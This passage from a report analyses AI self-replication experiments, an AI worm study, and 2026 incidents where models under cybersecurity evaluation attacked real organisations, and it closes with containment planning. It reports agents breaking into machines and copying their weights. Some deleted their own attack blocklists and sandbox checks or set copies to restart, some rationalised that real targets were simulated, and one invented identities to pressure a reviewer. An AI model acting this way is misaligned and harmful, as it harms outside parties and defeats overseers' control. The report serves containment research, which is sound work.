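| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 33% |

The hosted models found breaking in easier than the later stages. Claude Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 runs, copied the weights in 32 and started the inference software in 26, but only six copies answered a request. GPT-5 copied the weights in 20 runs but never started the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B failed most often between taking control, which it did in 30 runs, and starting the second agent, which it did in only 15. Separate tests of these two stages would probably have missed failures in the step between them. The University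 of Toronto experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reduced such failures by giving its agent ready-made replication tools.

Success rose from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The next model will probably fail less often, so containment planned around a measured failure rate may not hold for it. However, the 81 percent is for Opus 4.6 installing a weaker model, not a copy of itself. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves under the Fudan definition.

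To test whether a copy could make further copies, Air and colleagues saved a snapshot of a target where replication had succeeded and used it to attack a new target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 percent of runs at the second stage and 6 percent at the third. The copies took control of their targets more often than the original had, but they failed more often at transferring the weights and getting them to run.

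Snapshots let the researchers try each stage many times, starting from a saved success. Without them, a run with one attempt per stage would have completed all three about once in 1,000 tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). Each snapshot is also a stored machine with a working model and harness, so experimenters should lock snapshots up like virus samples and delete them afterwards.

The container network was isolated but still allowed some outbound traffic. The hosted models were told in their prompts that the target had internet access, and in a minority of successful runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository, instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. An alarm for large transfers between the two containers would have missed these downloads. A local copy of the repository would have allowed the same behaviour without an open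 connection, much as GQ's imitation mail server did for spam programs.

### Four machines in four countries

Air and colleagues then repeated the chain without containers. They rented four virtual machines with public internet addresses, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, from three cloud companies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its weights and harness there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The researchers then ended the experiment, with the last copy fully operational.

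The prompt included an instruction to copy the file it was stored in, so each new agent received the same instructions. The prompt needed to contain only the file's name, not its own full text. Von Neumann's tape avoided endless self-description in a similar way.

The prompt gave each agent one target, always under the same name, and a setting on each machine mapped that name to the next machine's address. As long as every agent attacked only its target, R could not exceed 1, and the population grew by at most one copy at a time. The paper does not specify whether a firewall also restricted the machines' traffic, so it is unclear how much this limit depended on agents following the prompt. Without a firewall, outsiders could also have reached the deliberately vulnerable web applications.

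The agents' prompt described the test environment as isolated, but the machines had public addresses. This false description could make a stray attack more likely, because an agent has less reason to hold back if it treats everything it can reach as part of the test. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models had attacked real systems during evaluations where they had been wrongly told in the prompt that there was no internet access.

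The run showed that the chain did not depend on Docker or on snapshots, but a single run can't establish a success rate. At the one-in-three rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved in the containers, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts. A test on four virtual machines in a private network would have shown nearly the same thing, except for the effect of long-distance transfers, and an agent that used a wrong address could not have reached a machine outside the test.

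### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

The Fudan and Palisade experiments both relied on powerful hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), of Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether small models could self-replicate on household devices such as television boxes. Their three main experiments tested different parts of the problem.

In one test, a model of 9 billion parameters tried to get inference running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware and succeeded on eight. In another, the researchers themselves spread a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reported that each box cost $55 and had four gigabytes of memory. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 34,000 a day. An agent that has to read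 long error messages could use up much of a day's tokens on a single installation. This fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a replicator would take days to double.

The third experiment tested the copying cycle. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes a firewalled network of eight cloud machines, each imitating an Android device. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed the cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻. Each emulated device had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on success against real devices.

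GLM-5.2 was too big for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Switching off that server would have stopped all further spread, which made the experiment easier to contain. But this meant the test did not include what worries Zhou and Freeman most, a replicator with no central point to shut down. They roughly estimate that models small enough for such devices will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate.

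The agents could also pass on notes about what had gone wrong. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded at setting up inference 45 percent of the time in the first generation and between 61 and 84 percent of the time in later ones. Access to a stronger model for advice did not help, apparently because the small model could not formulate useful questions. Inherited notes matter for containment because they can raise R during an experiment without any change to the weights. An experimenter who wants a steady population should delete the notes between generations or measure R again in each one.

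### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the Anthropic experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had engineered the setup to succeed. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, thought the post was a useful reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

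Kurtzer is right on the first point if self-replication means that a model copies itself, because GLM-5.2 copied something else. He is also largely right about hacking, because an open port with no login takes little effort to get through. But Zhou and Freeman had stated both limits themselves, and their forecast is about what smaller models will soon be able to do. The hardware experiment supports part of that forecast by showing that unfamiliar devices are a weaker barrier than one might expect. The smaller models that Zhou and Freeman tested managed many of the individual steps, but they could not yet direct the whole cycle because they made mistakes when combining them.

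The Palisade study is open to the same objection about planted weaknesses. Its targets had one flaw each and no defences, and they stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues concede this, but reply that the kinds of flaw are common, that models are getting better at exploitation anyway, and that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. The defence is fair, but nobody can use the study's success rates to calculate R for the real internet. R would pass 1 at a success rate of one in three if each copy attacked more than three targets. The rate could be far lower against defended machines. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle.

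The agents also had explicit orders, including to start a second agent and not to stop until it was running. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. This is a good description, but a program without intentions of its own is no easier to contain, as the Morris worm showed.

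The size of a model's weights is a more practical obstacle. Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, some 360 million times as much as Duff's virus, and take more than two and a half hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, that their agents used several transfer methods, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder. The comparison with companies has little bearing on an experimenter, who knows what to look for and has no other traffic to confuse it with. Limiting all outgoing data to one gigabyte would keep weights of this size inside, but an agent could still send out a harness and a prompt, which are tiny, and combine them with weights downloaded onto an outside machine.

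### Which test to choose

| Test | What a success shows | What it leaves open | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills, as in Black and colleagues | The agent has the skill | Whether it can join the skills together | Low if the services are simulated |
| Access to a second machine, as in Pan and colleagues | The agent can install a working copy | Whether it could get a machine by itself | A working copy exists and may act unexpectedly |
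| Break-in and copying on a closed network, as in Air and colleagues' containers | The steps work together against weak targets | How the agent would fare against defences | The agent is attacking, and any route out exposes other people |
| Break-in and copying on public addresses, as in Air and colleagues' four-machine run | The chain works on ordinary rented machines | How often it works | A wrong address can belong to a stranger |

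An experimenter can often stop before the riskier designs. GPT-5 got the weights onto the target 20 times but never started the model. Testing only whether it could start a model, on a machine it already had access to, could have revealed this weakness without any attack. Combining the steps is worthwhile once the agent passes each one separately, because the remaining question is whether it can move from one step to the next and recover from mistakes. Even then, the break-in and the copying can often be tested in separate runs. The full chain needs the strongest containment because the agent has been told both to attack and to copy itself.

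### How company policies treat replication

Some AI companies publish safety policies that list capabilities requiring stronger safeguards once a model has them. Autonomous replication used to be prominent among these. According to a May 2026 summary by Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed it as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved it from the tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model.

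The companies relaxed these rules while measured capability was rising, which looks awkward. One argument for the change is that a threshold for hosted models does little about open-weight models that can already replicate in a laboratory. But an open-weight model that copies itself a third of the time is also a reason to keep testing stronger models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still includes self-replication among the five risks it assesses. Anyone planning an experiment with a new model should not assume that its developer has tested it for replication, and should run the component tests before connecting it to a second machine.

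## Containing an AI worm: the University of Toronto experiment

In Palisade's containers, each agent faced one target machine. A University of Toronto team led by the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot let an AI worm spread through a simulated company network of 33 machines for a week at a time, and published the results on 2 June 2026. The worm tried to take full control of those machines, so the team had to assume it could disable any safeguard installed on them.

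### What the worm did

The network imitated servers, workstations and small devices such as printers and cameras. The team planted at least one weakness on every machine and installed no defensive software. Each of the 15 runs began with one agent on one machine. The agent looked for other machines, tried to gain administrator rights on them and installed copies of itself, which did the same. Copies shared any passwords they found and reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine.

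After seven days, copies had reached 20.4 machines on average. The longest chains, in two runs, were seven generations long. Attempts to break in succeeded 44 percent of the time, but the rate varied widely by machine, from all 15 attempts on one to one of 54 on another. Once an agent had broken in, it installed a working copy 88 percent of the time, using the ready-made replication tools.

A containment barrier that has stopped one agent a few times may not stop a population of agents, because the population can make many more attempts. The 15 runs included about 1,000 attempts to break in, or 66 per run. If copies attacked a barrier that often, and each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the barrier would fail in nearly half of all runs (1 − 0.99^66).

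The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the language model. That gave the experimenters time to notice a problem, but they will have less time with faster models. The results are weak evidence about R on a real network, since every machine in the test was vulnerable and reachable from every other.

The worm had no internet access in the experiment, although Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, reported that it could read new security advisories online. The team instead gave it stored documents about flaws made public after the model's training, and it took full control of the three machines with those flaws in 41 of 67 attempts. An agent without internet access can still use information newer than its training if the experimenter supplies it.

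### The copies had no model of their own

The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one powerful GPU. But in the 15 main runs, the worm copied only its harness, not the model's weights. The copies sent their requests back through the chain of parent copies to the first machine, which passed them to a shared group of 30 GPUs outside the simulated network. This let the team run many networks at once.

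The team tested the missing step separately by giving the agent administrator access to machines with GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts, the agent set up a working model there and started a copy of itself that ran on that model.

The researchers wrote that the worm has no single point of failure, because surviving copies can share whatever models are still running. The main runs did not test this part of the design. Switching off the shared GPUs, or just the first machine, would have left every copy in a run unable to plan its next step. This dependence made containment easier, as it did in Anthropic's test with emulated Android devices. Experimenters who mainly want to study how an agent spreads can deliberately keep the weights outside the test network.

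### Agents that edited their own limits

The worm's code contained a list of addresses it must not attack, such as machines the team might use for monitoring. More than once, agents found the list and removed the address they planned to attack.

Each copy also checked that it was inside a virtual machine before it started work. The check was faulty on two operating systems, so new copies there shut down at once. Several times, the parent copy read the error message, found the check in the new copy's files, deleted it and tried again successfully.

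Nobody had told the agents to do either of these things. In both cases the limit was an obstacle to the task they had been given, so there is no need to suppose that they wanted to escape. Mutations in Tierra damaged the organisms' limits at random, whereas the Toronto agents could work out which piece of code was stopping them.

The team concluded that containment controls must run where the agent has no privileges, because an agent with administrator rights on a machine can switch off a firewall, monitoring program or stop command there. The team therefore ran every agent inside a virtual machine and enforced containment from the host computer, whose hypervisor controls what the virtual machines can reach. It rejected containers, which the Fudan and Palisade experiments used, because they provide weaker isolation than virtual machines.

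### The four layers

| Layer | What it does | Failure it covers | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-deny egress | The host blocks all traffic from the virtual machines except a few permitted kinds | A copy tries to reach a machine outside its own test network | It has to let web requests through to the proxy |
| Proxy with stored downloads | A separate server answers web requests from files saved before the run | A copy needs to download software, which would otherwise require an open connection | The proxy might contact the internet itself |
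| Isolation of the laboratory's servers | The servers block their own outgoing traffic | The containment software leaks a request, for instance to look up an address | It assumes the agent has not taken over a server |
| Attestation service | The agent must obtain a permit before it starts | A researcher accidentally starts the worm on a laptop | Anyone who can edit the code can remove the check |

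Through the proxy, agents could install the packages they needed, and a request for anything else returned an ordinary error.

The team called the four layers independent, but they back each other up less than that suggests. The first layer is enough for most kinds of traffic, but not for web traffic, because it relies on a routing rule to send web requests to the proxy. If an operator deleted that rule by mistake, requests could bypass the proxy. A watchdog program checked the rule every 60 seconds and restored it if necessary, which could still leave a gap of up to a minute. The team had verified that the network connecting its servers had no route to the internet, which should have stopped requests from getting out during that gap.

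A separate health checker continuously tested all the containment rules. If a rule failed, the attestation service stopped issuing permits until it was repaired. New copies could not start during that time, but copies already running did not need to renew their permits and could keep running. This limits growth during a fault but does not replace a stop command.

Attestation guards against someone mistakenly running the worm outside the laboratory, where the other layers offer no protection. The worm shut down unless it received a permit from an attestation service, which checked that each request came from the virtual machines' address range. The service also had to prove its identity cryptographically, because a home or office network might use the same private addresses.

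The team did not count attestation as a security barrier, and some agents did delete one part of the check from new copies. A researcher who takes files from a finished run should therefore assume that the safeguard may be missing and open the files only on an isolated machine.

### Risks that remained

The team listed the ways out that its four layers did not close:

- **A flaw in the hypervisor.** An agent that exploited one could take control of the host, where most of the enforcement ran. The team used the same basic hypervisor as large cloud companies but needed more of its features, which leaves more places for a flaw.
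- **Direct access to GPUs.** In the separate tests of model installation, virtual machines controlled physical GPUs directly. Cloud companies avoid this for customers they do not trust. An agent would have had to complete three difficult steps in a row to escape this way.
- **The services on the host.** Virtual machines could contact five of these, including the one that passed requests to the language model. The team rated the risk as low.

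After the experiments, a review found a small gap in the host's firewall. An agent with administrator rights could have sent messages to the host under a false address, though it could not have received a reply. The team has a stricter rule for future experiments.

According to the team, the worm would have needed previously unknown flaws in well-maintained software to escape, but it had demonstrated skill only at exploiting known weaknesses in ordinary programs. That argument is reasonable for a small model from 2025 but would be poor for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which U of T Engineering News' *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* credited with an unprecedented ability to find hidden flaws. Reusing the Toronto design with a stronger model requires a new safety case, and the researchers expect that further layers of containment will be necessary.

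### Counting copies without trusting their logs

Each agent recorded its plans, commands and results in a central database. The program that wrote these records was part of the worm's own code, so an agent that changed its code could also have made the records wrong, even by accident. The team therefore used the logs mainly to reconstruct the order of events, and confirmed the results in two other ways:

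1. After each run, a script outside the worm logged in to every virtual machine. It looked for running copies and for traces of copies that had started and later stopped.
2. A second program, on the host, contacted the access point that the worm had set up on each captured machine and tested whether it had administrator rights.

The published figures include only what both the logs and these probes showed. This is much better evidence than the agents' own reports, but both probes still relied on responses from machines that the worm might control. An agent trying to hide could have falsified those responses. Reading a paused virtual machine's memory and disk from the host would avoid that problem. The probes also covered only the 33 known machines, so they could not have found a copy outside the experiment.

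The team used a language model to classify why attacks failed, based on the agents' command histories, so those reasons are less certain than the counts of copies.

### The copy that the researchers missed

In one run, the team accidentally packaged the worm with a configuration file containing the passwords they used to manage the test machines. The agents found and shared the passwords, and spread much faster than usual. The passwords did not work on the containment system or anything outside the simulated network.

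At 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but overlooked one. It still had the passwords, sent them to its new copies and caused a second wave. The team left this run out of its main results.

Duff missed a machine in 1987 because it had rejected his clean-up program. The Toronto team had far better control of its machines but still missed a copy of the worm, because it was stopping the copies one at a time. Pausing every virtual machine from the host would have halted every copy, including any the team had not found. The researchers could then have restored each machine from a clean image.

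The accident also shows that independent checks can create a security risk. A program that inspects every machine needs access to all of them, and an agent that finds the program's passwords gets the same access. Experimenters should keep these passwords on the host and search the worm's package for them before each run.

### What the team withheld

Before publication, the team shared its findings with national science, security and defence bodies and asked how to release them responsibly, according to U of T Engineering News. Papernot said that others were already working on such worms in private and that he wanted to give defenders time to prepare.

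The public paper does not name the model, and it leaves out parts of the harness, most details of the replication tools, and the code. The team was arranging through the university to share material with vetted researchers under agreed conditions. Antivirus laboratories exchanged samples in a similar way, and both arrangements have the same weakness, that a recipient can pass the material on. The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the experiment.

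The team left out features that would help the worm hide or resist removal. The worm did not encrypt its messages, disguise its code or erase its traces, and the team did not design it to survive a restart. These omissions made the copies easier to find and the prototype less useful to a thief. But in two runs, agents set their copies to restart automatically after somebody stopped them. The researchers removed these arrangements when they appeared. An agent that writes its own code can add a dangerous feature that its designers left out.

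### Outside assessment

Most outside comments were about the threat such worms pose. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that the result should be a wake-up call like the Morris worm. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not on the team, used the same phrase in an interview for *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026). Lie had reviewed the paper, according to a New York Times article that The Star republished as *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026).

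Others doubted that the worm would do as well elsewhere. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, told The New York Times that AI systems are clumsy and do odd things that can set off defences. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln told Goldman that a worm carrying its own model would have to move very large files, which defenders could detect. In *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026), Michael Agee pointed to the abundance of easy targets, and Bob Hutchins warned against overstating the result but approved of doing such work in a controlled academic setting. The team accepts that its network was unusually easy to attack.

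None of these commentators reported inspecting the containment. Only the team has said that the layers worked and that nothing got out. The team's openness about its mistakes makes these claims more credible, but 15 runs without an escape would by themselves show only that the escape rate is probably below 18 percent. This estimate also assumes that the runs were independent, but they shared the same kind of host and the same firewall rules.

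Papernot complained to Bresge (2026), in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, that the public has to rely on "trust instead of proof" when AI companies describe their systems. The public also has to trust a laboratory's description of its own containment. The Toronto team recommends that independent experts review containment plans separately from the scientific results. This review should take place before the first run, because the team found the gap in its firewall only after its last run.

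## AI test runs that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested for cybersecurity skills attacked real organisations on several occasions. The tests did not measure self-replication, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported no case of a model copying itself out of the test environment. The attacks are still relevant to containment because replication tests use similar environments, and an agent's actions can count as an escape even if no copy gets out.

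On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the public model repository. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. In six, a model broke into an outside organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. All three happened in environments built by the security company Irregular. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the environments had no internet connection, but they did.

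| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside organisations. Anthropic does not find out until August. |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in the July review takes place. |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cybersecurity tests the same day. |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents. |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations. |
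| 30 July | It publishes its first account. |
| August | It finds the January incident in a set of transcripts that the first review missed. |
| 9 September | It publishes a longer assessment, after a scan of about 481 million transcripts. |

Anthropic judged the Claude Opus 4.7 incident the most harmful. The target was a real company that shared its name with a fictional one in the exercise. The model obtained login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

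Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that was publicly available for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, probably all of them scanners that security companies use to check new software. One scanner leaked login details, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company running that scanner. In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into the accounts of an organisation unconnected with the exercise and downloaded files.

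The two organisations that Anthropic reached at first had not noticed anything. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular raised an alarm that stopped the runs either, although each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### How the models responded to signs that the targets were real

In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often.

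Mythos 5 noted early in the run that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' date was 2026. To test how reasonable this belief was, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh instances of the same model. These instances judged that 79 percent of the evidence came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly identified signs of the real internet in only 1 percent of its actions.

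In replays, stronger hints made Mythos 5 more likely to write that the internet might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. When told explicitly that a machine was live on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, but in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

The research model stopped after identifying the system it had broken into as a real company's. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. In July, Anthropic had taken the original stop as a hopeful sign because the model was the newest of the three. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, 57 percent of replays would still be attacking after 100 actions (0.945^10). Anthropic could not tell whether the chances were independent.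 If they were not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

Another set of replays tested a reminder to stay within the hosts and accounts named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder appeared immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when it appeared three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a run of more than a thousand actions is therefore a weak safeguard. The Toronto agents edited their limits, but for Mythos 5 a limit could lose its effect as the run went on.

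In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

### The checks that failed

Nobody tested every route to the internet before the runs began. One attempt to contact an outside machine from inside each environment would probably have revealed the open connection. The Toronto team's health checker ran such tests continuously.

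Nobody watched the runs live. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its thirtieth action and published its package at about its 1,400th, so an alarm on the first outside connection would have given the experimenters more than 1,300 actions to intervene. An alarm that looks for attacks is hard to use in a cybersecurity test because the agent is supposed to attack something. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* makes this point about its own logs and adds that the incidents usually began late in a run, often after hundreds of turns. Outside connections are a much clearer signal if the environment is supposed to have none.

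Responsibility was unclear between the two organisations. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular has since promised a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the two had not agreed in writing whether the test should have internet access. Irregular also failed to notice that its fictional company's name matched a real web address. It now plans to repeat this check before each run, because someone could register a matching address after the test is written.

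The prompt made matters worse because it wrongly stated that the models had no internet access and set no limits on where they could search. Palisade's prompt had similarly described its four public machines as isolated. Anthropic thought that a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents, but the replays of Mythos 5 make me less confident of that.

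Some agents also had no legitimate way to finish their tasks. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. In replays where researchers told the model it could end the task if the environment had failed, it always did so within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it had been unable to abort its task.

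### Why 4.3 per 100,000 is not an escape probability

Six affected runs out of 141,006 gives

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.0000426,

or about 4.3 per 100,000 reviewed runs. This is more than the older record offers, since nobody knows how many virus and worm experiments there were. If every run had had the same independent chance of reaching an outsider, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000.

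But the runs shared environments, so an open connection in one environment put every run there at risk. None of the six runs that reached outsiders could have done so in this way from a properly sealed environment. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 of the 141,006 reviewed runs had the fault, and that these included all six. The rate would then be 0.6 percent among the runs with the fault and zero among the rest. Somebody planning 1,000 more runs should expect about six to reach outsiders if their environment has the same fault, and none if it is sealed. The average rate across all the reviewed runs predicts 0.04, which is wrong in both cases.

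The actual breakdown of the 141,006 runs is not public. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the runs covered.

The four Opus 4.7 runs were not independent, because the same coincidence of names affected all of them. Counting incidents instead of runs halves the rate to 2.1 per 100,000. The same scenario also led other companies' models to attack real systems. OpenAI (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, reported that its models had attacked a real website that shared a fictional target's name in an Irregular test. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's testing. Irregular traced the issue to a single scenario. That explanation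 fits the runs against the company with the matching name, but Anthropic's other incidents happened in different scenarios.

The rate depends just as much on the denominator. The later scan of 481 million transcripts covered many kinds of work besides cybersecurity tests. It contained seven affected runs, including the January case, or about 1.5 per 100 million. That rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, even though the models had done slightly more harm than Anthropic knew about in July.

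A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a far higher rate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, with internet access deliberately left open so that agents could download tools. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs.

| Runs counted | Affected | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |
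| AISI, all models | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 2.9% |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 | 44 | 0% |

AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but both the models and the conditions differed. Every AISI run had internet access, and some prompts contained an error that led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The error does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

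AISI's runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Agents in later runs found and used those accounts. Separate virtual machines do not keep runs apart if the agents can all write to the same website. In a replication experiment, this would also make R hard to measure, because a copy in one run might succeed only because an agent in another run helped it.

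AISI stressed that no agent broke out of its sandbox. The actions still count as escapes because AISI had meant the agents to download tools, not approach strangers. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on someone's vigilance.

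AISI noticed within about three days of the first such action, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incident and about seven to find its January incident.

### An operational failure or a fault in the models?

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up rather than in the models' dispositions. The models had left through an open connection that they had been told did not exist, and had kept working on their assigned task. Irregular likewise thought the runs against the company with the matching name revealed nothing notable about any particular model. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts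 to find four models* also called the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures.

Casar objected that Anthropic had begun looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing suggested its own systems would have caught them. He considered it a problem in itself that a model could reach a correct conclusion and then reason its way past it, as Mythos 5 had. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attacks, but Casar said nobody outside the company could check this while it withheld its logs. He asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents.

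A week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, published the Mythos 5 transcript and revised its view. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now held that the models had read the evidence with bias and pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic had also tested its safeguards on the three main incidents. It found that one public model's cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three, and a separate filter for autonomous actions would have blocked two.

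The open connection explains how the agents got out, and the models' reasoning explains what they did next. A closed connection would have kept all seven runs from reaching real systems, whatever the models believed, and Anthropic agrees. Better-behaved models would have reduced the harm but could not be relied on to prevent it, given the 30 percent rate in the newer models.

Anthropic may still have missed some incidents. Its first review used AI agents to search the records and missed a whole set of them. The second used a simple filter for signs of internet access, then had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts the filter picked out. This review found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. But a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5^4), so the result is a weak test of how much the second review overlooks.

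### Changes since the incidents

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models, and briefly its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of testing with these changes:

- A live monitor blocks an action if a model probes the boundary aggressively or unexpectedly gains internet access. It then ends the task and alerts a person.
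- High-risk internal tests run in stronger isolation.
- Outside testers should block the internet by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Before a series of runs, testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers should confirm that the task can be solved.
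- Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.

Verification deals most directly with what went wrong, but it will need time, and Irregular said that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The monitor needs to act on network traffic as well as on what the model writes. Anthropic tried another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run. That monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning.

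AISI is building finer network controls and live monitoring for its cybersecurity tests, and will require a reason each time it gives an agent internet access. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. According to Casar, OpenAI also quarantined the model at the centre of the Hugging Face incident and postponed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. He noted that an OpenAI team had seen unauthorised communication in late May, but that nobody had reported how significant it was. To be of much use, monitoring also requires that whoever sees a warning has a clear duty to stop the run.

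METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined some of these events. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (ITPro) reported that OpenAI had already published METR's review of its incident. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers had received employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December. The investigation could settle whether anybody at either company had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July, a question Casar put to Anthropic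 twice.

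## Planning a contained replication test for an AI agent

A team planning a replication test can avoid a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular by making each decision in order and writing it down before the agent starts.

Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent with open weights can copy itself across three machines, A, B and C. The agent runs on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models that replicated in Palisade's tests, and starts on A. The test succeeds if the agent installs a working copy on B and that copy installs another on C.

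### How an AI agent differs from older replicators

The safest of the old barriers does not carry over to AI agents. Tierra's organisms could not run outside their simulator, but an AI agent uses the commands of ordinary operating systems, so a copy can run on any outside computer with enough memory and a suitable processor. Running the agent on a made-up machine would not help, because success there would not answer the team's question.

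An agent can also change its own code, as the Toronto agents did when a limit blocked them. The Xerox worms could lose a safeguard only through a fault, so limits and stop commands inside each copy were more reliable for them than they are for agents.

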